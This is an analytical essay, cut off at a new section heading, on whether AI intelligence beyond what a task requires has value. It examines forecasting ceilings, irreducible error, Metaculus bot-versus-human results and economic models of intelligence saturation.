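# Does intelligence beyond what a task requires have any value?

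## The claim, its premises and the terms it needs

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two players who make no mistakes always draw. The game has only 765 essentially different positions, and anyone can play it perfectly by following a short list of rules: complete a row if possible, block the opponent's row, make or block a double threat, and otherwise prefer the centre and then the corners. In 1975, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a machine that plays perfectly, almost entirely out of Tinkertoy, a children's construction set. The most intelligent being imaginable could do no better than draw against it, and a player who never makes a mistake gains nothing by being cleverer.

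Some people argue that much of the work AI systems do is like this, and that once a system far exceeds what a class of tasks requires, making it more intelligent adds nothing. The claim appears in forecasts of how much superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) would change the world, in doubts about paying for ever larger models, and in everyday advice to pick the smallest model that does the job.

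"Intelligence" in this debate mostly means *capability*, or how well a system can perform cognitive tasks. The *task requirement* is the lowest capability at which performance on a task is as good as it can usefully be. Any capability above that level is *surplus intelligence*. The *marginal value* of intelligence is the extra benefit from a small increase in capability, with everything else unchanged.

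On a graph with capability along the bottom and the value of the work up the side, the line for noughts and crosses starts near zero, because a player who overlooks two in a row loses to almost anybody. It rises as the player learns to block, and again when the player learns to spot double threats. From the task requirement onward, the line is flat. Marginal value is the slope of the line, so it is zero there.

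The point at which more intelligence stops improving results depends on how people score the task. The Tinkertoy machine is already at that point if the aim is never to lose. But if the aim is to beat careless opponents as often as possible, two players who never lose can still differ in how often they win. A player who opens in a corner leaves the opponent one safe reply out of eight, while opening in the centre leaves four. Choosing the safe moves most likely to trip up a particular opponent takes some idea of how that opponent thinks, so this aim requires more intelligence, though still not much.

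Treating capability as a single axis is also a simplification. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that nobody can reduce it to one linear quantity without arbitrary choices. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies a book warning about superintelligence, concedes the same point. This matters because all systems that meet a task's requirement perform alike on it, so nobody can see surplus by watching the task itself. Anyone who calls a system "far more capable than the job demands" is judging it by its performance on something else, usually something harder. A model can far exceed a job's demands in mathematics and still fall short in a more mundane skill that the job also involves.

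### Three claims of different strength

Someone who calls extra intelligence useless may mean any of three things. The single-task claim is that extra intelligence adds nothing on one task. The class claim is that it adds nothing on any task in some class, such as recipe questions or routine customer emails. The general claim is that further intelligence adds nothing at all.

The class claim does not follow from the single-task claim, most obviously because tasks in a class differ. A model that can explain how to boil an egg may not be able to plan a wedding dinner for a kitchen with one oven. A less obvious reason is that even if every task in the class has its own requirement, there may be no single level of capability that is enough for all of them. For example, repeating back a list of seven digits needs a memory for seven, a list of seventy needs a memory for seventy, and no memory is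 large enough for every list. Logicians use the term "quantifier shift" for the mistake of inferring "there is a level sufficient for every task" from "for every task there is a sufficient level".

A defender of the claim can close that gap by naming a limited class of tasks and showing that the system can do the hardest one, not just the average one. The defender also has to assume that the tasks aren't parts of a larger job, because an error rate that is acceptable in one task can ruin a job made of a thousand of them.

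The general claim follows from the class claim only with a further premise, that the class covers everything anyone wants from the system. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has held the class claim while rejecting the general one. In August 2025, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he told reporters that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and would not get much better at it, but also that models were still improving rapidly. These statements are consistent, though it is less clear whether he was right about chat. His stated reason was that models had passed the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can seem human to a judge in conversation. People also use chat to ask about their tax returns and their test results, where a human-sounding answer can still be wrong.

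### The argument in five premises

The route to the general claim runs as follows.

1. Each task has a requirement, beyond which performance stops improving.
2. Ordinary cases of the task reveal that requirement.
3. The requirement stays put, whatever rivals can do.
4. People use the system only for such tasks.
5. Surplus brings no other benefit, such as speed or lower cost.

Therefore surplus intelligence has no value.

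If all five premises hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid. Better performance is ruled out, the task's requirements will not rise, there is no other work to use the surplus for, and it brings no side benefits. The dispute is therefore over the premises. Rejecting one shows only that surplus intelligence could be valuable in the way that premise ruled out.

Premise 1 can hold either because there is nothing left to get wrong, as in noughts and crosses, or because the remaining error is irreducible, since the outcome is partly random or the information does not exist. Premise 2 concerns knowledge of what a task requires. Without that knowledge, surplus might still be worthless, but nobody could say how much of a system's capability was surplus. A buyer who has watched a model handle fifty routine requests knows what those requests demanded, but has to guess about the next one. Premise 3 holds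 for noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can at least draw against anyone. It may fail in law, where a lawyer who was good enough last year may not be good enough against a better opponent. Premises 4 and 5 extend the argument from a class of tasks to the general claim.

The Tinkertoy machine meets every condition on the list. It never loses, so its performance cannot improve. The game is small enough that a person can check every position, so rare cases can't cause unexpected failures. No opponent can make the task harder. The machine has no other task, and nobody needs its next move quickly. Surplus intelligence is completely worthless only when all these conditions hold, and an AI system that people consult about whatever comes up meets far fewer of them.

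### Who makes the claim

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) opens *When will language models be good enough?* with a comparison to aircraft, borrowed from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. By the mid-1960s airliners had been getting faster for years, and many people expected this to continue. Boeing put its main effort into a supersonic airliner and treated the 747 as a secondary project. Some sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the Atlantic crossing time was not worth the expense and noise. Raffel wonders whether language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, will follow the same pattern. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training them grows about fivefold each year.

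Raffel also asks whether a model needs to be able to settle Erdős conjectures, a famous set of hard mathematical problems, to supply a taco recipe. He then retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to fix a small display bug. Fable built a framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better, and that the extra capability mostly lets people be lazy.

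These examples support different conclusions. Passengers would have been glad to arrive in half the time, so the aircraft's extra speed had value, but it cost too much. That differs from what the business scholar Clayton Christensen called overshooting, where a product improves beyond what its customers can use. The taco recipe does seem to be a case where extra intelligence adds no value, as long as recipes are all the person wants from the model (premise 4). The display bug is a harder case for Raffel than he allows. Somebody has to supply the tools for the weaker model, and if the stronger one saves a person that work, the saving is a benefit of the kind premise 5 rules out. People often pay to avoid such work, even if one can call that laziness.

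Raffel hedges his claim and limits it to "some tasks". He also doubts that further gains are worth their cost, and that doubt holds even if performance never levels off completely. He suspects that "big enough" is much smaller than today's frontier models, and suggests that researchers work on shrinking models that are already good enough.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), a proposal for "right-sized" AI, lists competing definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capability and the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with a boundary that moves as the technology advances. This moving boundary is part of the claim's appeal, because if a task's requirement stays fixed while the frontier advances, the surplus on that task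 keeps growing.

Cheaper models follow behind the most capable ones. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Raffel points to reports that recent open-weight models, when properly set up, come close to the late-2025 frontier as coding agents while running on modest home hardware. So a model on somebody's own computer may now be able to do a job that only a frontier model could do a year or so ago. This is good evidence that smaller models come to meet particular requirements, but we can infer little from it about how many of the things people want done have requirements that low.

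A bolder version of the claim comes from the opening post of an internet forum thread. The poster imagines a scale of intelligence on which a dog scores 3, a smart human 7 and a genius 9. Medicine has about 60,000 known conditions and human biology is finite, so perhaps an AI doctor needs a 25 to understand all of it. The extra intelligence of a doctor that scored 4,000 would be wasted, like the power of a 200-horsepower lawnmower. The poster then argues that because the laws of physics are finite in complexity, more intelligence at some point stops helping with anything.

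This is the general claim in full, and it infers too much from finiteness. A finite problem may have a ceiling, but the ceiling could be very high. Draughts is finite, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and a team using up to 200 computers at once took 18 years to work out that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess is finite too, and nobody has solved it beyond endings with a handful of pieces. The score of 25 is a guess, but even if it is right, it is far above the genius's 9, so by the poster's own numbers AI doctors could improve a great deal before any extra intelligence was wasted. One replier in the thread *Does intelligence stop mattering for problem solving beyond a certain point* disputed premise 3 instead, writing that other intelligent beings always present a challenge and that crime would be an easy problem if all criminals were stupid.

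### Why forecasters care

Anyone forecasting the effects of superintelligence has to take a view on the shape of this line. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, borrowed the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei wanted people to ask how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon. He rejected both the view that better-than-human intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

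In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much better machines would speed up research. In one example, machines account for a third of research spending, and the different research tasks hold one another back about as strongly as estimates suggest for a typical field. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress would rise only by a factor of (2/3)⁻², or 2.25. Progress keeps speeding up as the machines improve, but it approaches this limit because other inputs fail to keep up, a pattern that some economists call intelligence saturation.

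The same question bears on the demand for larger models. Sellers charge for models by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, and more capable models generally cost more per token, so customers waste money on surplus intelligence that does nothing for them. The companies that train the models have more at stake. In *Three Observations*, an essay from earlier in 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If more intelligence no longer adds value, the next step is worth nothing. If value rises in proportion to intelligence, each step is worth as much as the last but costs ten times more, so the steps soon cost more than they are worth. Spending can keep growing at this rate only if the value of each step grows about as fast as its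 cost. Altman asserts that it does. He calls the value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential", and so sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gives no evidence for this in the essay.

By August he was telling reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, Axios reported. He added that most of the capacity then under construction was for running models rather than training new ones, and demand for running them could keep growing even if nobody wanted a cleverer model.

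## Tasks where performance has a ceiling

Premise 1, that performance on each task stops improving at some point, could be true for three reasons. The task may have a known best answer, its outcome may depend partly on chance, or intelligence itself may have an upper bound, which would limit performance on every task. The evidence is much stronger for some of these ceilings than for others.

### Known best answers

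In draughts, or checkers, a draw is the best result a player can force against perfect play. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) reported the long computer search that proved this, and put the game at roughly a million times the complexity of Connect Four. According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007), even the most skilled player cannot beat a computer with access to the results, and the computer can win only if its opponent makes a mistake.

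Without a proof of where the ceiling is, people can easily mistake the best performance so far for the best possible. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Scott Alexander, 2026), when a computer first beat the human chess champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead, but programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns. The best human play is therefore at least that far from perfect. Nobody could have learned this by studying the champion's games in 1990, because there was no stronger player to compare him with.

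A task can also have a definite right answer and still demand far more capability than people have. Laboratories can measure the shape a protein folds into, so predictions of that shape have a clear ceiling. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, human efforts levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and DeepMind's AlphaFold system then reached about 90%. The human plateau was far below the ceiling. The same was true of the mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 after people had failed at them for decades.

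### The argument from irreducible error

Most work has no proven best answer, so the more important argument concerns chance. Its best-known version is in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "irreducible error" to mean error that can't be avoided because the phenomenon itself involves randomness. They accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but they think human limitations matter that much in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they argue, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit it sets.

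"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two tasks where performance has a ceiling. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own interests.

Hardly anyone doubts this argument's first claim, that chance limits forecasting. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* cites the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect", who concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future seem impossible, partly because nobody can observe the present exactly. The argument's other claim, that humans are already near the limit, is disputed.

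In a 2025 podcast interview with the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan said that some crimes are premeditated, but many happen on the spur of the moment or depend on chance events, so no one can tell from a defendant's record whether they will commit one. He also said that people in some jobs have hit the ceiling. He thinks writers don't get much better because it isn't clear what better writing would be, and doctors are limited by medical knowledge rather than computing speed. Medicine is a weaker example of a ceiling because research can supply the missing knowledge, although research needs experiments as well as intelligence.

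### What a perfect forecaster would score

A small calculation shows how a ceiling of this kind works. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

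If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and no other forecast does better on average. The expected score is 0.21 plus the square of the difference between the forecast and the true chance. Moving from 50% to 60% therefore improves the expected score from 0.25 to 0.22, while moving from 60% to 70% improves it only from 0.22 to 0.21. The marginal value of skill shrinks as the forecaster nears the limit and is zero once they reach it.

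The difference is also hard to see in practice. Over 99 independent questions like this one, the forecaster who says 60% would beat the perfect forecaster about one time in seven by luck. It would take well over 300 questions for the perfect forecaster's average lead to be twice as large as the amount luck typically shifts it.

The "true chance" in this example may only reflect what the forecaster knows, though. Suppose half of the 70% events have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart will say 70% every time and score 0.21 on average. One who can will average 0.17. So 0.21 was the limit only for forecasters with a certain amount of information and insight, and a better forecaster could beat it even though the events were just as random. Some error would remain for any forecaster, but nobody can tell how much from the errors of the current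 best one.

Published scores don't show how close forecasters are to the ceiling either. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasters on an index where 50 is guesswork and 100 is omniscience. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, score 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. He notes that all three scores are closer to guesswork than to omniscience. However, even a perfect forecaster would score well below 100 on questions whose outcomes are uncertain, and would score only about 54 if every question had a true chance of 70%. A score of 69 could therefore be very close to the best possible or far from it, depending on the questions.

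### The prediction against the 2026 results

Forecasting is a good test because Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction about it that could be proven wrong. At the end of 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) made the opposite prediction, giving a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI help at forecasting geopolitical events.

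The closest comparison comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which has run tournaments between AI bots and ten professional forecasters since 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each of 99 scored questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing those forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on separate questions, then combined each group's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

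The score on a yes-or-no question depends on the probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures below come from the spring report and Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
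|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

A score of −20 is roughly the gap between giving a 70% chance and a 57% chance to something that then happens. At −0.26, the gap is between 70% and 69.8%, which is practically a tie. Wilson reports that individual professionals still did well in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. The best bot therefore outscored six of the ten professionals, whereas in spring humans had taken nine of the top ten places.

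Bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In August 2026, De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he changed his mind. In September, an AI won the cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

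The Cup is weaker evidence about judgement than it looks, because it rewards persistence. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered that many too. A bot's ability to keep answering questions without tiring is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the bot forecasts any given question more accurately.

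The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in question difficulty, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses old, one-time forecasts by individuals, not forecasts that teams keep updating. The company has an obvious interest here, but its objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction refers particularly to teams.

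On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can also copy the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, because they are given that price. A system that repeats it will tie with the market however much room there is for improvement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at the 527 forecasters tested by August and found none that demonstrably beat the price they were given.

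So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, though narrowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published about a year after their essay, said that their claims about forecasting and persuasion were "already being falsified". Its evidence on forecasting was that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about a year behind superforecasters. Their prediction was about trained humans, so even parity with superforecasters wouldn't contradict it. On persuasion, the reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. That doesn't show that a model can get people to act against their own interests.

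The reply's point about AlphaFold is better. According to the reply, the limit people had reached in protein prediction was a human one, not an irreducible one, and we may not be able to tell from our present position how random the world is. That is correct, but AlphaFold can't show that geopolitics has similar room for improvement over human performance, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape and nothing comparable fixes the result of an election in advance.

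### How to read a tie

Once AI systems catch up with humans, they should stop improving if humans are close to the limit, but pull ahead if humans are well short of it and AI is still improving. Matching human performance therefore doesn't show which case holds. The score doesn't show the distance to the limit either because, as Alexander argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters can only be measured against one another. Perfect accuracy on an easy question, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, doesn't show skill.

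The bots' progress slowed in the latest Metaculus results, which looks a little like a ceiling. They gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At that pace they would have gained several more by the summer, but they gained only one. However, the scoring would produce a slowdown even if the bots were still improving steadily. In the Brier example, a forecaster 20 percentage points from the true chance loses 0.04, one 10 points away loses 0.01, and one 5 points away loses 0.0025. Halving the error each season therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, and something similar happens with the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. The confidence intervals are also too wide for one season to show much.

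Later scores will help show whether humans are near the limit. If they are, newer models should stay level with the professionals, and the two groups should increasingly give the same probabilities. If there is still room to improve, the bots' score should go above zero and keep rising each season by more than luck can explain. A lasting lead for the bots would refute the claim that humans are near the limit, but a lasting tie would support it less strongly, because bots that read the same news as people and learn from human writing could get stuck near the human level for reasons unrelated to randomness.

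Metaculus could test now whether the professionals and the bots have reached the ceiling, by combining their forecasts and checking whether the result beats both groups. If two forecasters give different probabilities for the same event, the average of their forecasts always has a better (lower) Brier score than the average of their two scores. For example, if the true chance is 70%, forecasts of 60% and 80% each have an expected score of 0.22, while their average, 70%, has an expected score of 0.21. Two forecasters who disagree but score equally well therefore can't both be at the ceiling.

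In the spring tournament, a team of the top two bots did better than the top bot alone, so the top bot had room to improve. According to the spring report, in all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, the one that reasoned more scored higher. Those bots were not the very best in the tournament, but more reasoning still raised scores at their level.

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. He attributes the opposing case to Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of forecasts for American football and box-office revenue. Prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films, which suggests that the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could predict. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, using salary caps and draft systems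 to even out the teams. Good forecasts beat guesswork by 0.04 Brier points in the football data, compared with 0.13 for professional forecasters on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. Forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty on those questions as the sports figures would suggest was possible.

He also estimates how much better the best possible AI might be, by analogy with earlier advances such as the arrival of prediction markets and the improvement of chess programs. Suppose a market run by very good human forecasters puts an event at 50%, and the event will happen. On his three estimates, the best possible AI would assign it an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%. The estimates are rough, and he calls some of the arithmetic behind them napkin maths. They suggest that AI may well be able to forecast better than the best humans, perhaps by a few percentage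 points on a typical question.

Forecasting also covers different kinds of tasks. Alexander thinks someone who really understood AI and economics might know nearly everything there is to know about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, but that no amount of understanding would make this possible for a football match. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he notes that researchers still need to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A ceiling on ordinary yes-or-no questions wouldn't show how well AI handles conditional ones.

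### A bound on intelligence itself

The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a ceiling that doesn't depend on the task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls for a definition of intelligence that lets us compare machines with each other and with humans, and defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. This is narrower than capability. A system that needs a million examples to learn a game may end up playing better than a person who learned from ten, but by Chollet's definition the person is more intelligent.

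In a March 2026 post, Chollet wrote that intelligence is a conversion ratio and therefore has an optimum. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, there is little left to gain. Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and takes Chollet to mean that human intelligence is already close to the optimum.

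Chollet is surely right that a ratio of this kind can have an upper limit, since no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. The claim about how close humans are to that limit is harder to support. Towell gives *Solomonoff induction* as the theoretical optimum. This idealised method weighs every possible computable explanation of the evidence and favours the simpler ones. No real computer can carry it out in full, and nobody has measured how close people come to it.

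Towell cites a human score of about 85% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed, as evidence that people learn efficiently. The score is decent evidence that people learn well from a few examples. But people wrote the puzzles for people to solve, so a high score can't show that no mind could learn much faster. Towell disagrees with Chollet on much but still accepts that humans are near the optimum in this narrow sense, which seems to me to concede too much.

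Towell's own objections are that the optimum depends on the kind of problem, and that no learning method is best across all possible problems. Human minds suit the problems that human ancestors faced, so they may be well short of the best for others. This doesn't prove that people are far from the optimum in the actual world, which contains only some of the possible problems. But anyone who claims that people are near the optimum has to say for which problems.

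Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, it excludes processing speed, working memory and perfect recall, which he treats as separate from intelligence. He accepts that machines will have the advantage in these, but argues that people can get most of the benefits from external tools such as notebooks and computers. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but can't help anyone hold them all in mind at once and notice a pattern across them.

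Towell's example, AlphaFold, shows that Chollet's bound would do little to support premise 1. The system learned from a large archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its learning was not especially efficient. By Chollet's definition, it may be less intelligent than a biology student. It still predicts protein structures far better than any biologist could unaided, and people use it for that capability, regardless of how efficiently it turned data into skill.

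## When something other than intelligence is the limit

A baseball batter will miss some balls no matter how intelligent he is. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording points out that the batter's brain already predicts the ball's path, allows for the wind and coordinates dozens of muscles. A better brain would do this better, up to a point, but some balls would still be out of reach or too fast for his body.

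So premise 1 can be true even when a task leaves plenty of room for improvement. A noughts-and-crosses player stops improving because nobody can force more than a draw. The batter could do much better with longer arms or faster muscles, but not by thinking harder. Arm length and muscle speed are *complements* to intelligence, meaning that they have to increase too for more intelligence to keep raising output.

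### A formula for the limit

Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu have built this idea into a model of a whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, combine two inputs, using a formula that economists have long applied to capital and labour:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, *P* is the physical input, and *I* is the intelligence input. *P* covers everything that requires somebody or something to be in a particular place, and *I* covers work that someone could do remotely through a computer. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical here, although both take a lot of thought. The weight τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the physical input matters. The exponent ρ (rho) is below 1 and sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is positive and complements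 if it is negative, in which case plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

The sign of ρ determines whether output has a limit. Raising a large number to a negative power gives a small number (100 to the power −1 is 0.01), so if ρ is negative, *I*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *I* grows. Output then approaches τ^(1/ρ) × *P*, which does not depend on *I*. If ρ is positive, *I*^ρ keeps growing and so does output.

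With *P* = 1 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Intelligence input *I* | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Ever larger | Approaches 2 | Grows without limit |

When ρ is −1, raising *I* from 1 to 2 adds 0.33 to output, while raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.16. The curve never becomes flat, so more intelligence always adds something, but beyond some level the gains are too small to matter.

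That level also depends on the other input. If *P* is 1, raising *I* from 10 to 11 adds about 0.015 to output. If *P* is 10, the same increase adds about 0.48, roughly thirty times as much. If a factory has few machines, its software may be far more intelligent than they can use, but the factory may need all of that intelligence once it buys more machines.

### How high the limit is

The dispute is therefore about ρ, and Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. Their baseline value is −0.67, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), of 0.6. A higher elasticity means that one input replaces the other more easily. They take the 0.6 from the middle of a range that Oberfield and Raval published in 2021 for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Kording and Marinescu reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like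 an intelligence input. This is a loose match, because much of what factory workers supply is physical work.

They chose τ = 0.2 to illustrate a case in which wages rise and then fall, so that number doesn't come from data either. With these two values, the limit is about 11 × *P*. An economy that starts with *P* and *I* both at 1 has an output of 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises its output to about 4.4, a hundred times as much raises it to nearly 9, and no amount raises it much above 11. That limit is distant, since an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 120 years to become 11 times larger.

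Kording and Marinescu also try other values of ρ. At −1 the limit falls to 5. At −0.1 it is almost 10 million, although a hundredfold increase in intelligence would still raise output only about 33-fold. Intelligence saturates in all these cases, so we can infer very little from saturation alone about how much more of it would be useful. The answer also depends on the starting point, since an economy that already had plenty of intelligence and few machines would be closer to its limit than one where the two were in balance.

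Once intelligence is abundant, output in Körding and Marinescu's model can grow only as fast as *P* does, and *P* grows slowly. According to Körding and Marinescu, capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, whereas the price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they add that manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take more than two years to complete on average.

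They also simulate an economy where virtual products replace physical ones fairly easily (ρ = 0.25), and in that economy intelligence never saturates. In real life, virtual products can replace some physical ones, as when a video call replaces a flight to a meeting, but they can't replace others, such as food. A single ρ for the whole economy averages over tasks with very different limits, so we wouldn't learn much about a particular task even from a good measurement of it.

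### What the productivity studies measured

Besides studies of IQ and earnings, Kording and Marinescu cite the history of computing and research. Even at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, though computing power was growing far faster than that. Research productivity has been falling by 8–10% a year as the number of researchers has risen. Some studies of particular tasks found that generative AI raised productivity by 15–56%, but broader studies found much smaller gains. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. American users surveyed in late 2024 reported saving 5.4%, or 1.4% when averaged over users and non-users.

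All these findings are consistent with saturation, but most are also consistent with other explanations. A chatbot from 2024 may have saved people little time because it wasn't capable enough, or because they hadn't yet worked out how to use it. To show saturation, a study would have to find that each improvement in capability brings a smaller gain than the last. The decline in research productivity could even be evidence against saturation, because if the easy discoveries are gone, the remaining ones may require more intelligence than researchers have.

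*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a newer study of programmers, comes closer to the right test because it measures the gains from AI at each stage of the work. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

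| Stage of the work | Output as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

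Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (ρ = −3) between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which makes the two strong complements. If a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, even an unlimited supply of code would raise its output by only 26% without more human effort.

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code makes up 25–35% of software development. The rest includes reviewing, debugging, meetings and working out what to build. If AI did the writing and testing instantly, and everything else took as long as before, a team could produce 33–54% more. The paper also cites 2025 data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose 91%.

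More pull requests don't necessarily mean more new features either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. After the order, among pull requests whose titles showed the type of work, those with an AI label were 8 percentage points more likely than the others to be bug fixes. But AI tools may title the same work differently from people, and the researchers couldn't count the features that reached customers because they had no release records.

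Even finished software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data can't show whether the additional apps weren't very good or people hadn't discovered them yet.

Unlike the batter's arms, these bottlenecks are mostly mental. Kording and Marinescu would count the mental work of reviewing code, testing it and deciding what is worth building as intelligence. The figure of 0.25 therefore can't be used as the missing measurement of ρ, because it describes how AI output combines with human effort while people still do the reviewing. Demirer and colleagues say that the constraint may loosen if future models write code that needs less review.

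Their results give some support to this. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and the interactive agents that followed raised them by a further 20%. If programming had been close to a fixed limit, the later tools should have added less than the earlier ones. The comparison isn't a clean test of capability, though, because the agents also do more stages of the work.

### Output that users cannot check

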